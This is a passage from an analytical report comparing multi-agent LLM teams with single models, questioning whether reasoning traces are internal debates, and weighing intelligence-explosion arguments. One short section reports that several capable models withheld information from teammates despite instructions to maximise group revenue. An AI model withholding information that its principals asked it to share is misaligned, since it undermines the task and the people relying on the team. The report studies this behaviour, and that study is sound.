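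The automatically designed teams still failed to beat the vote. A team the researchers designed by hand had a better balance of accuracy and cost than the vote on every reported model except GPT-4o. In this team, one agent turns the question into a structured plan, others fetch the prices and calculate each investor's result, and an ordinary program assigns the work and picks the winner. So a well-planned team can be worth its cost, although some of its advantage may come from using a program for the coordination and final comparison.

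### Nine studies on the same terms

*PACE*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, re-examined the published results of nine studies, including all those above. Five reported both a single run and a stronger baseline, such as a vote, for the same tasks. In these five, teams beat the single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the stronger baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the single run were small enough to have been chance.

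Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that used a vote or a matched budget, and did no better in 74% of the 474 comparisons. The average difference was negative in all eight studies that had such a baseline. The ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, plotted accuracy against cost. Teams scored 2 points higher at roughly equal cost, but there were only two such comparisons.

Whether a method looks useful can depend on the baseline. One automatic team designer led by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit.

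The average of −4.2 points can't be generalised to all teams, because the nine studies were not a systematic sample and six of them set out to examine teams sceptically. One study supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations, and only two studies matched teams and single models on a resource such as thinking tokens or iterations. *PACE* notes that Jwalapuram and colleagues' baselines are the best of several results, which favours the single model. Leaving out any one study doesn't change the direction of the overall result, but a different choice of studies might.

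The preprint also reports its own experiment, which tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Five copies debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its uncertainty interval suggests that debate is unlikely to be more than 3.5 points better than voting given the same number of tokens.

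The content of the messages mattered little. In a control condition, the debaters received messages of the same length about a different question and still got 55.0% right. Real debate also made the agents agree on mistakes more often. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### When each agent holds different facts

In all these debates the agents saw the same question, but messages can add information only when agents hold different evidence. *PACE* tested agents with different evidence on 200 hidden profiles. Groups of students did badly on this kind of task because they didn't pool their facts.

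Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Each also saw two of six other criteria, which favoured the right candidate. A single agent given all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens.

| How the five partial views were combined | Right choice | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 5 answers | 7.7% | 3,965 |
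| Vote of 30 answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guess | 25.0% | none |

More votes made the result worse, as the jury theorem predicts, because each agent's own facts pointed to the decoy.

Debate beat the vote of 30 by about 17 points with almost the same resources, but not because the agents pooled their facts. Every agent mentioned both of its private criteria in only 6% of problems. Debate also did worse than the version with irrelevant messages, which was about as good as guessing. When the other four agents all named the decoy, an agent abandoned it only 4% of the time in a real debate, but 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by breaking up the agreement.

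A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did no better on a smaller set of 50 problems. It was right every time when it had all the facts and never when the facts were divided among agents. It put 94% of its text into private thinking, which the other agents couldn't read.

These are small models and an artificial task, so stronger models might share more, though ability alone doesn't guarantee it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a task where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that couldn't help from those that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

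Explicit rules for what to send roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill, while small rewards for sharing helped models that withheld information.

### How teams go wrong

Poor sharing is only one way for a team to fail. Cemri and colleagues (2025) list 14, and Kim and colleagues use that list in their own analysis. The failures fall into three groups: the task or the roles are badly specified, the agents misunderstand or work against one another, or nobody checks the result properly. Raters agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories are reasonably clear.

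Only the second group of failures is specific to teams, since a single agent can also receive a vague task or forget to check its work. A list of failures therefore doesn't show that teams fail more often, and some arrangements reduce one kind of error while adding another. In Kim and colleagues' runs, agents working alone left out something they had already established at rates of 16 to 25%, compared with 8.3% with a coordinator. Coordination failures, such as two agents misreading a message or disagreeing about who does what, added 1.8% in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrids, which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

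Programming agents have many chances for this kind of confusion because they change files that others depend on. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models which do well alone often do worse when they have to collaborate, and asks whether current training prepares them to work with others. If it doesn't, today's results may reflect how developers train models more than what teams of models could do.

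Mixing different models, another possible remedy, has helped little so far. In *PACE*, mixing two small models made their errors less alike but raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Compared with teams using only the stronger model, centralised mixed teams did 12.6 points worse and decentralised ones did 2 points better.

### Accuracy, elapsed time and breadth

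Developers who use teams often want something other than the most accurate answer for the tokens used. Anthropic, which published an account of its multi-agent research system in 2025, recommends teams where separate contexts, parallel work or specialised agents bring a clear benefit. Teams can use many more tokens. Kim and colleagues cite a figure of 15 times as many from Anthropic's account, though they don't say what the comparison is with. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on what the developer wants to gain.

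Saving time is the easiest advantage of a team to defend. Suppose a research job requires reading 40 reports, at three minutes each, and then ten minutes of writing. One agent reading them in turn needs 130 minutes. Ten agents reading four each, with one of them writing at the end, need 22 minutes, if short notes are enough for the writer. The notes may lose something, but the team finishes almost two hours sooner. A comparison at equal tokens would not measure this time saving.

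Breadth of search, the number of sources or possible solutions a system covers, improves accuracy only if there is a way to recognise a good one, as in human groups. If one attempt to fix a program works 20% of the time and a reliable test can tell which attempts work, ten independent attempts will produce at least one working fix 89% of the time. The agents don't need to communicate for this. Communication helps if it stops them from duplicating work, but Kim and colleagues estimate that more than one agent worked on 41 to 50% of the subtasks even in teams that communicated.

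A fair comparison must also give the single model access to the test. In a trial on 80 programming problems, *PACE* divided the information among agents and checked their code. Debate then beat a version with irrelevant messages by 8.7 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 19 points. The trial is too small to show whether a checker makes discussion worthwhile.

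We know of no equal-budget test on the frontier models of late 2026. Most of the tests here used models from 2024 and 2025, and *PACE* used small models that anyone can download for its own experiments. Newer models can work alone for longer, which makes them harder for a team to beat, but they may also be better at dividing work and sharing information. A useful test would give one such model and a team of them the same token budget, tools and checkers on a job that splits into parts, then report accuracy, elapsed time and the number of distinct sources separately.

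## Is a single reasoning model already a group?

A language model working alone often writes as if it were arguing with somebody. It proposes an answer, objects that the answer can't be right, and tries another approach. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, do this most. If these passages are a real debate between different points of view, then a test of one model against a team compares two kinds of team.

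### Minds made of parts, and reasoning made for argument

In the 1980s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In one of his examples, when a child builds a tower of blocks, a process called Builder calls on others that choose a spot, add blocks and decide when to stop. The process that adds blocks calls on simpler ones that find a block, grasp it and let go. Minsky called these processes agents, but most of them don't count as agents in this report, because a process that only closes a hand has no memory and makes no choices. On Minsky's view every person is a society, so we can't use his theory to determine whether a task needs more than one person.

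In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others, and less for solving problems alone. According to *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), which applies the theory to debates between language models, fast intuition usually supplies a conclusion and slower reasoning then finds support for it. A person reasoning alone therefore tends to defend a first guess, while in a group somebody else has a motive to attack it. The critic might not have to be a separate person, so a model that wrote both sides of the argument might get some of the same benefit.

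### How to count voices in a text

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models do this. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built from the same base models, giving each model 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each reasoning trace (the written chain of thought) and counted instances of four conversational behaviours. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the chance that a trace shows a behaviour at least twice, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace.

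| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Setting views in conflict | not reported | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Ordinary models rarely wrote this way, whatever their size. DeepSeek-R1 also did it more on harder problems. Gemini's counts agreed well with a second model's and fairly well with a person's, so the difference in the writing is probably real.

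Gemini also divided each trace among the perspectives it detected and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini found seven perspectives in the trace, including an inventive writer and a stickler who objected to added meanings. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent reading of the study, estimates from the study's graphs that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and ordinary models 1.4.

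To check this method, Kim, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers were close to the true number, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that Gemini can separate real speakers, but because every debate had at least two, it doesn't show whether Gemini would also find several people in the notes of one careful mathematician. Testing it on essays in which a single author raises and answers objections would help. The personality scores had no comparable check.

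### Debate or checking?

A person checking sums on paper will write things like "Wait, that makes 20, not 32. Let's try dividing." By the study's definitions, this could count as a conflict of perspectives, because it corrects an error, and as a shift of perspective, because it switches approach. It could also count as verification and backtracking, two of the four "cognitive behaviours" that Kim, Lai and colleagues measured separately. The conversational and cognitive counts will therefore tend to rise together even without a debate.

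This matters for their statistical account of why reasoning models are more accurate. They estimate that conversational behaviours and social roles, such as disagreeing or asking for an opinion, explain a little over 20% of the advantage, partly by encouraging checking. Even if that figure is right, most of the advantage comes from elsewhere. Two of the study's authors later made a stronger claim with a co-author in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). As part of a broader case that intelligence is social, they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage.

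### Turning up the surprise

Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence about causes. Kim, Lai and colleagues did this with a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They chose a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise or realisation, and strengthened it while the model wrote.

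The model was playing Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%. It also increased all four conversational behaviours and all four cognitive ones.

The effect is large, but it has a simpler explanation than debate. A wrong answer in Countdown is easy to recognise, so a model that checks its result more often can reject it and try again. If one attempt works 27% of the time, two independent attempts will include a success 47% of the time, and three will 61% of the time. Two or three tries would therefore account for the doubling without a second point of view. Kim, Lai and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared behaviours, but the two accuracy figures are not matched for length.

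Other results from the same experiment also suggest that conversation is not the main cause. Weakening the feature suppressed all four conversational behaviours, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. So most of the 28-point gain seems to come from something specific to the surprise feature.

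Strengthening it also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, which Kim, Lai and colleagues take as a sign of more diverse perspectives. But their two categories cover 20,891 of the 32,768 features, including features for programming terms and financial concepts. Text that jumps between approaches would probably activate more of these whether or not it reflected different perspectives.

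In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution. They took features that seemed to track reasoning and inserted a few words associated with them into ordinary text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model and data. They also point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" may simply make a model write "wait" more often, which then changes what it writes next. They did not test the surprise feature, but its description ties it to particular words.

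### Taking the words away

If words like "oh" and "wait" carried a debate that the model needed, blocking them should make its answers less accurate. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a few dozen such words, including "we", in two small models that also imitate DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers.

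| Test | 1.5B model, normal | 1.5B, words blocked | 7B model, normal | 7B, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| Academic questions | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| School mathematics | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Accuracy mostly rose slightly outside mathematics, but the results in mathematics were mixed. The models could still check and revise their work without the words. The 4,096-token limit on answers may have favoured anything that shortened them.

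Two earlier papers found similar results. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) took its list of banned words from QwQ-32B, one of the two reasoning models in the societies of thought study, and reported more efficient reasoning at acceptable accuracy. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), discouraging "wait", "but", "however" and similar words saved about 1,000 tokens per answer, with almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics problems.

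These experiments show that a model can reason without conversational wording, but not that it can reason without changes of perspective. A model may write "A second method gives 12" and contradict its earlier answer without using any of the banned words. To test whether it needs changes of perspective, researchers would have to suppress the contradictions themselves, which would also stop the model from checking its answers.

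### Training on dialogue

Kim, Lai and colleagues also trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning on Countdown. They rewarded correct answers and formatting but not conversation. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 steps. The model increasingly wrote questions to itself and contradicted itself, but it rarely reconciled the conflicting approaches. By step 120 it was writing "we". The researchers read this as two simulated personas recognising that they are a group, though mathematicians who work alone also write "we".

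Their most convincing experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. One group of models first learned from 500 example dialogues between two to four named personas, and the other from monologues that solved the same problems correctly. At step 40, Qwen models prepared on dialogue reached 38% and those prepared on monologue reached 28%, though the two groups finished almost level. With a Llama model of similar size, the scores at step 150 were 40% for dialogue and 18% for monologue.

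Since the problems and final answers were the same, something about the dialogues helped, but it may not have been the number of speakers. In the sample dialogue that Kim, Lai and colleagues print, the personas reach 20, notice that they need 32, and start recalculating. The sample monologue solves the problem directly and verifies the answer. If the other examples are similar, only the models given dialogues had examples of recovering from a mistake. A fairer control would be monologues with the same mistakes and corrections.

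Models prepared on Countdown dialogues also later learned faster to spot false political headlines. But on this task Kim, Lai and colleagues compared them only with models that had no preparation, so monologues might have helped as much. The January version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* claimed faster improvement over both base models and models prepared on monologues, but the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, claims it only over base models.

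### Are there distinct perspectives inside the network?

A model's text might read as one voice while its internal activity contains several, or the other way round. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for eight "personas" inside four models. These personas were stages of problem solving, such as planner, solver and verifier, rather than characters with opinions. For each one, they compared the network's activity under prompts that encouraged the behaviour and prompts that discouraged it. The difference gives a direction in the network's activity, which they tracked as the model reasoned.

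The eight directions overlapped so much that only about two to four were independent. Solver and verifier were among the closest pairs, which fits poorly with the idea that one voice proposes and a different one checks. The directions matched the behaviour visible in the text better than chance in all four models, but only two models' directions beat a method that always ranked the most common behaviours first. The directions also did not clearly predict correct answers better than random directions did. Pushing the models towards particular personas at particular points raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points in three models and lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. Some of the overlap may come from the prompts used to find the directions, so these results are weak evidence against distinct perspectives, but they also give little support for them.

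Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The independent reading adds a third possibility, that the model combines several hypotheses and the result only resembles a conversation. The newsletter Import AI (2026) went much further, taking the study as one of several signs that language models are "becoming alive".

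For now, I think the evidence favours treating the apparent group in a reasoning model as a style of writing that goes with checking and backtracking. The text may still affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that the traces influence the answers.

### Other kinds of internal plurality

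The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are parts of a single network. For each token, a small router selects a few experts, and the network adds their outputs together. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) generated training text with one such model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. The experts are closer to Minsky's simple processes than to members of a debate. They also can't explain the societies of thought, because QwQ-32B often produces them without any such experts, while DeepSeek-V3 seldom does despite having the same kind of experts as DeepSeek-R1.

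Some products, such as Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini, run several lines of reasoning in parallel and return one answer. If each line has its own context until the system combines them, the product is a small team behind one interface. The multi-stream model falls between a single reasoner and a team. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes it as one network that writes several channels at once, such as an answer, its reasoning and an audit, with a mask that controls which channels can draw on which.

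| Arrangement | Is memory shared? | Can goals differ? | Are messages limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspectives in one chain of thought | Yes, one context | They can defend different answers, but training rewards them jointly | No, everything written stays visible |
| Mixture of experts | Yes, one context | No, developers train them together | Experts exchange no messages, and the network adds their outputs |
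| Multi-stream model | In part | Channels can have different roles | Yes, by the mask |
| Parallel threads | Not until the system combines them | Yes, if their instructions differ | Yes, if only answers or summaries pass between them |
| Debate between separate models | No | Yes, if their instructions differ | Yes, to the text they send |

The "perspectives" in explicit debates may also be little more than instructions. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells one model to be a rigorous formalist and another to be a creative explorer. But each debater can reason where the others can't see it. In a single chain of thought, a later voice can read every word of an earlier one and, through the attention mechanism, use internal states that the words don't fully express.

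### What depends on the count

By the definitions used here, a reasoning model with one chain of thought is a single agent, even if a reader hears many voices in it. If one agent can contain something like a debate, the usefulness of debate is not evidence against single agents. Even if Kim, Lai and colleagues are right about everything, their models got the benefit within one context, without relay messages or the losses that come with them. This might help explain why explicit debate adds so little to a capable model, which may already raise many of the objections that another copy would.

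If a defender of groups replied that such a model succeeds because it is a group, every success of a single model would count as a success for groups, and no experiment could favour the single agent.

An internal debate also can't replace everything that separate agents provide. Its voices have no private facts to pool, save no time because they take turns, and can't vote independently of one another.

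## Does intelligence alone give general capability?

Intelligence alone doesn't give an agent the data, equipment or permission that many tasks require, but a more intelligent agent may need less of them and be better at getting them. General capability here means the ability to do most of the work that people and their organisations do. Whether one very intelligent system could have this ability depends on how far thinking can make up for everything else the work requires.

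### Were earlier leaps in intelligence social?

Evans and colleagues think the popular picture of the future, in which one giant mind keeps improving itself, is "almost certainly wrong". On their account, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, so Evans and colleagues call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which could copy themselves to work on parts of a problem and then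 combine the results.

This history makes a social future plausible, but it doesn't rule out others. Nobody could enlarge or copy a human brain, so people could only become more capable by organising themselves and their knowledge better. Engineers can change the size, speed and design of an artificial mind, so AI may have other ways to become more capable.

The first example also fits the pattern badly. Evans and colleagues take it from Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis that primates living in larger groups evolved larger brains. If Dunbar is right, social life led to an upgrade to individual brains. The scribe is a weak example too, because one person with a spreadsheet could now keep his accounts and understand what they were for. And since Evans and colleagues count the apparent debate inside a reasoning model as social, even a single giant mind could confirm their prediction if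 its reasoning resembled a debate.

Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, admires Evans's work but objects that groups produce stupidity as well as intelligence. His evidence is academic science, where each extra investment brings a smaller return. He wonders whether the two now roughly cancel out, in which case agents that learned from human society would soon get stuck where people are. Falling returns could also mean that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, which would slow a single mind just as much. Holme is more convincing when he says we should stop arguing from analogies with human society, which he admits doing himself, because developers may optimise AI agents in ways that make them quite unlike people.

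Researchers can also go wrong by assuming that intelligence belongs to individuals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find two versions of this assumption in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Ontological individualism is the view that intelligence is a property of a single person or system. Methodological individualism is the practice of testing each system on its own, even if it will work among others. A model that passes every test alone might still fail in an office where it has to find out which colleague has the file it needs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim that the choice of goal affects what developers build, but they don't claim that collective machine intelligence would be a better goal.

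A group can also be the standard for judging a single system. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. That system could be a collective or one machine.

### Can an agent learn anything without others?

In *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, Paquette (2020) claims that an agent can get its first knowledge only through contact with others. Words mean what people agree they mean, so a reader can't learn from a book in Russian without linking its words to something familiar. Paquette concludes that no system can acquire knowledge by "simply crawling through a lot of data".

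This conclusion is part of an argument against the fear that a single AI could read everything ever written and overtake humanity within days. Paquette thinks people would first have to teach it about as much as a high school graduate knows, which would take at least a year, and that reading all the books would take at least another year. People would probably teach a group of agents, which would then teach the next generation, so there would never be just one.

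Language models are a serious problem for this view, because they get most of their knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, without anyone teaching them the words one by one. Paquette could reply that reading is a kind of contact with the people who wrote the text, but that would contradict Paquette's claim that reading isn't enough.

The argument also works better for words than for facts. A word's meaning depends on convention, but someone stranded alone could discover that a berry is poisonous by getting ill. If every agent needed a teacher, nobody could have been the first to know anything. Paquette adds that a Turing machine can't learn because it can't change its own table of rules. But a program can store a second set of rules on the machine's tape and rewrite them as it learns, which is essentially how learning programs work on ordinary computers.

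These objections do not refute the weaker claim that an agent needing to work with people must learn their conventions from them, or at least from what they have written.

### Is intelligence tied to its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, and the process repeats until AI far exceeds human intelligence. Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He noted that a human brain is specialised for human life and might not survive long in an octopus's body, that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He argued that most human ability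 is in books, tools and institutions, so civilisation improves itself as a whole, at a roughly steady rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with ways of predicting a coin. The rule "73% heads" works for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession works for any coin with a fixed bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

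(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of heads is 50% before the first toss and about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. But the rule can't detect a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon spot. So as long as the world contains patterns to find, one method can be more general than another, even though none works in every conceivable world. This seems a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, because the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns at all.

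Yudkowsky also replied that people with high IQs are weak evidence about far more powerful minds. All human brains have much the same size and design, so the differences between them don't show what a brain 100 times larger or a million times faster could do. He asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't equally rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Building a rocket takes techne that people accumulated over centuries, and a human who grew up without culture couldn't build one any more than a chimpanzee could. But a chimpanzee that grew up at a university wouldn't learn rocket engineering, so the human advantage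 needed both a better brain and inherited knowledge.

Yudkowsky's best example against Chollet is the game of Go. Human players built up their knowledge of it over many generations, and the program AlphaGo started from records of their games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had only the rules and played against itself, yet within three days it was far better than any human, without the culture that every human master depends on. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why general reasoning should be different from Go, though he grants that someone might find one. But a computer can play millions of games of Go internally, and the rules determine who won, whereas nobody has a program that can reliably determine whether a new drug is safe. Self-play can replace inherited knowledge where a system can generate its own reliable tests, and it is unclear how much of science is like that.

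### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways for a system to be far more capable than a person. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom argued that any of the three could eventually build the other two, but that they differ in what they can do directly.

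A mind 10,000 times as fast as a person's could do ten years of thinking in about nine hours, but waiting for the result of a three-month crop trial would feel like 2,500 years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their world sped up together, the minds would notice nothing, while people outside would see activity that soon became too fast to follow. Hutter therefore separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

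Adding minds helps when the work can be divided or when many attempts are useful. With a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, a million independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, but someone then has to find the right answer among a million. A better mind with a 10% chance per attempt would reach 90% in 22 attempts. If the key idea is too complicated for everyone in the group, adding members doesn't help. For this kind of reason, Bostrom thought quality superintelligence would be the most capable form.

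In theory, a big enough group could still imitate any single mind by following its program one step at a time, as a clerk can imitate ten others. But this would often take an impractical amount of work. Hutter reports estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. If eight billion people each did one operation a second, without mistakes or delays, they would need between 35 hours and two weeks to imitate one second of one brain. They would also need the brain's program.

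Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, won a game against thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains combine badly, because speech carries so little information. But one game is weak evidence, and Kasparov was probably stronger than any of his opponents, so the game mainly shows that thousands of opinions didn't make up for the skill the team lacked.

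We don't know how far thinking can improve beyond the human level. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper limit. Improving it, he writes, is less like building a taller tower than like making a ball rounder. This is plausible for some problems. After a few hundred tosses of a biased coin, for example, Laplace's rule predicts the next toss almost as well as any method could. For problems like designing a medicine, nobody knows how near people are to the limit. Even a mind with a human conversion ratio would benefit from more experience, memory and speed.

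All this assumes that we can roughly rank minds by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against a single scale, since very capable AI systems may still fail at obvious tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) replies that arguments about an intelligence explosion only need intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that other concepts do. That seems enough for Bostrom's comparison. But uneven abilities make general capability harder to achieve, because a system may be brilliant at most of a job and fail at the rest.

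### What thinking cannot replace

The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody could work out how to stop ageing just by thinking about existing data. Someone would have to run experiments on living things, and cells and patients take time to respond. Economists call two inputs complementary when more of one is of little use without more of the other. Intelligence has many complements besides experiments. A chip designer needs a factory, and a company with a new drug needs money for trials and a regulator's approval.

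In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked how much extra intelligence improves performance on a task when everything else stays the same, which he called the marginal return to intelligence. Scarce data can limit this return. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. The other limits he listed are the speed of the outside world, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He still thought AI might achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, because intelligence would be used to get around many of these limits over time.

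The disagreement between Kelly and Amodei is largely about how far thinking can replace other inputs. Suppose progress depends on thinking *I* and experiments *X*, both equal to 1 today. If every discovery needs a fixed amount of each, one after the other, the rate of progress is

2 / (1/*I* + 1/*X*).

Making *I* 1,000 times larger then doesn't quite double the rate. But suppose thinking can partly replace experiments, so that the rate is

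√(*I* × *X*).

The same increase in thinking now makes progress about 32 times as fast. Both formulas give a rate of 1 today, so we can't use the present rate of progress to tell which is right.

Yudkowsky made two guesses that depend on this kind of replacement. He suggested, without giving data, that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, without faster computers, might make progress 50 times as fast, while computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's researchers by at most a factor of 5. If research needed fixed amounts of thought and computing, one after the other, the first guess would mean that thinking takes up 98% of the time, so faster computers would make almost no difference. The two guesses are consistent only if researchers can change how they work, for example by running smaller experiments, which Yudkowsky says he expects.

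A good experimenter can need far fewer tests than a poor one. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected, and the laboratory can test a mixture of several samples at once. Testing the samples one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, takes at most 10. If each test takes a day, the second method saves more than a year on average. But however intelligent the experimenter is, no method can guarantee finding the infected sample in fewer than 10 tests, because a yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, and nine bits can distinguish at most 512 possibilities.

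The same reasoning applies to faster computers designed by AI. Hutter quotes an early argument of Yudkowsky's, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AIs running on these computers do the research, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. This works only if thinking is the only input. If 6 of the first 24 months go into building factories that can't be built faster, the doublings take 24 months, then 15, then 10.5, and approach 6 months each. Growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards, but it would never become infinite. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI inside Google DeepMind's roadmap to superintelligence* makes the same point about research in general, since even fully automated researchers have to wait for physical results.

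Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents usually find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He is right that this often happens, but getting around that bottleneck took millions of people several centuries, so his example also fits Chollet's view that improvement comes from civilisation. Permission is a different sort of limit, because an agent can get around a regulator only by persuading it or disobeying it, and a company that uses an AI to develop drugs would not want the AI to disobey.

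### One model, many copies

Language models are a useful test case because they seem to support both sides. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print and markets. They see a model less as an intelligent agent than as a new way for people to use what others have learned.

Language models do get their knowledge from human text, but people also learn most of what they know from others, and we still count them as agents. Unlike a library, a language model in a loop with the right tools can read an error message, change a program and run it again. Its dependence on human text also doesn't show that it will always need more of it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned without the human games that AlphaGo had needed.

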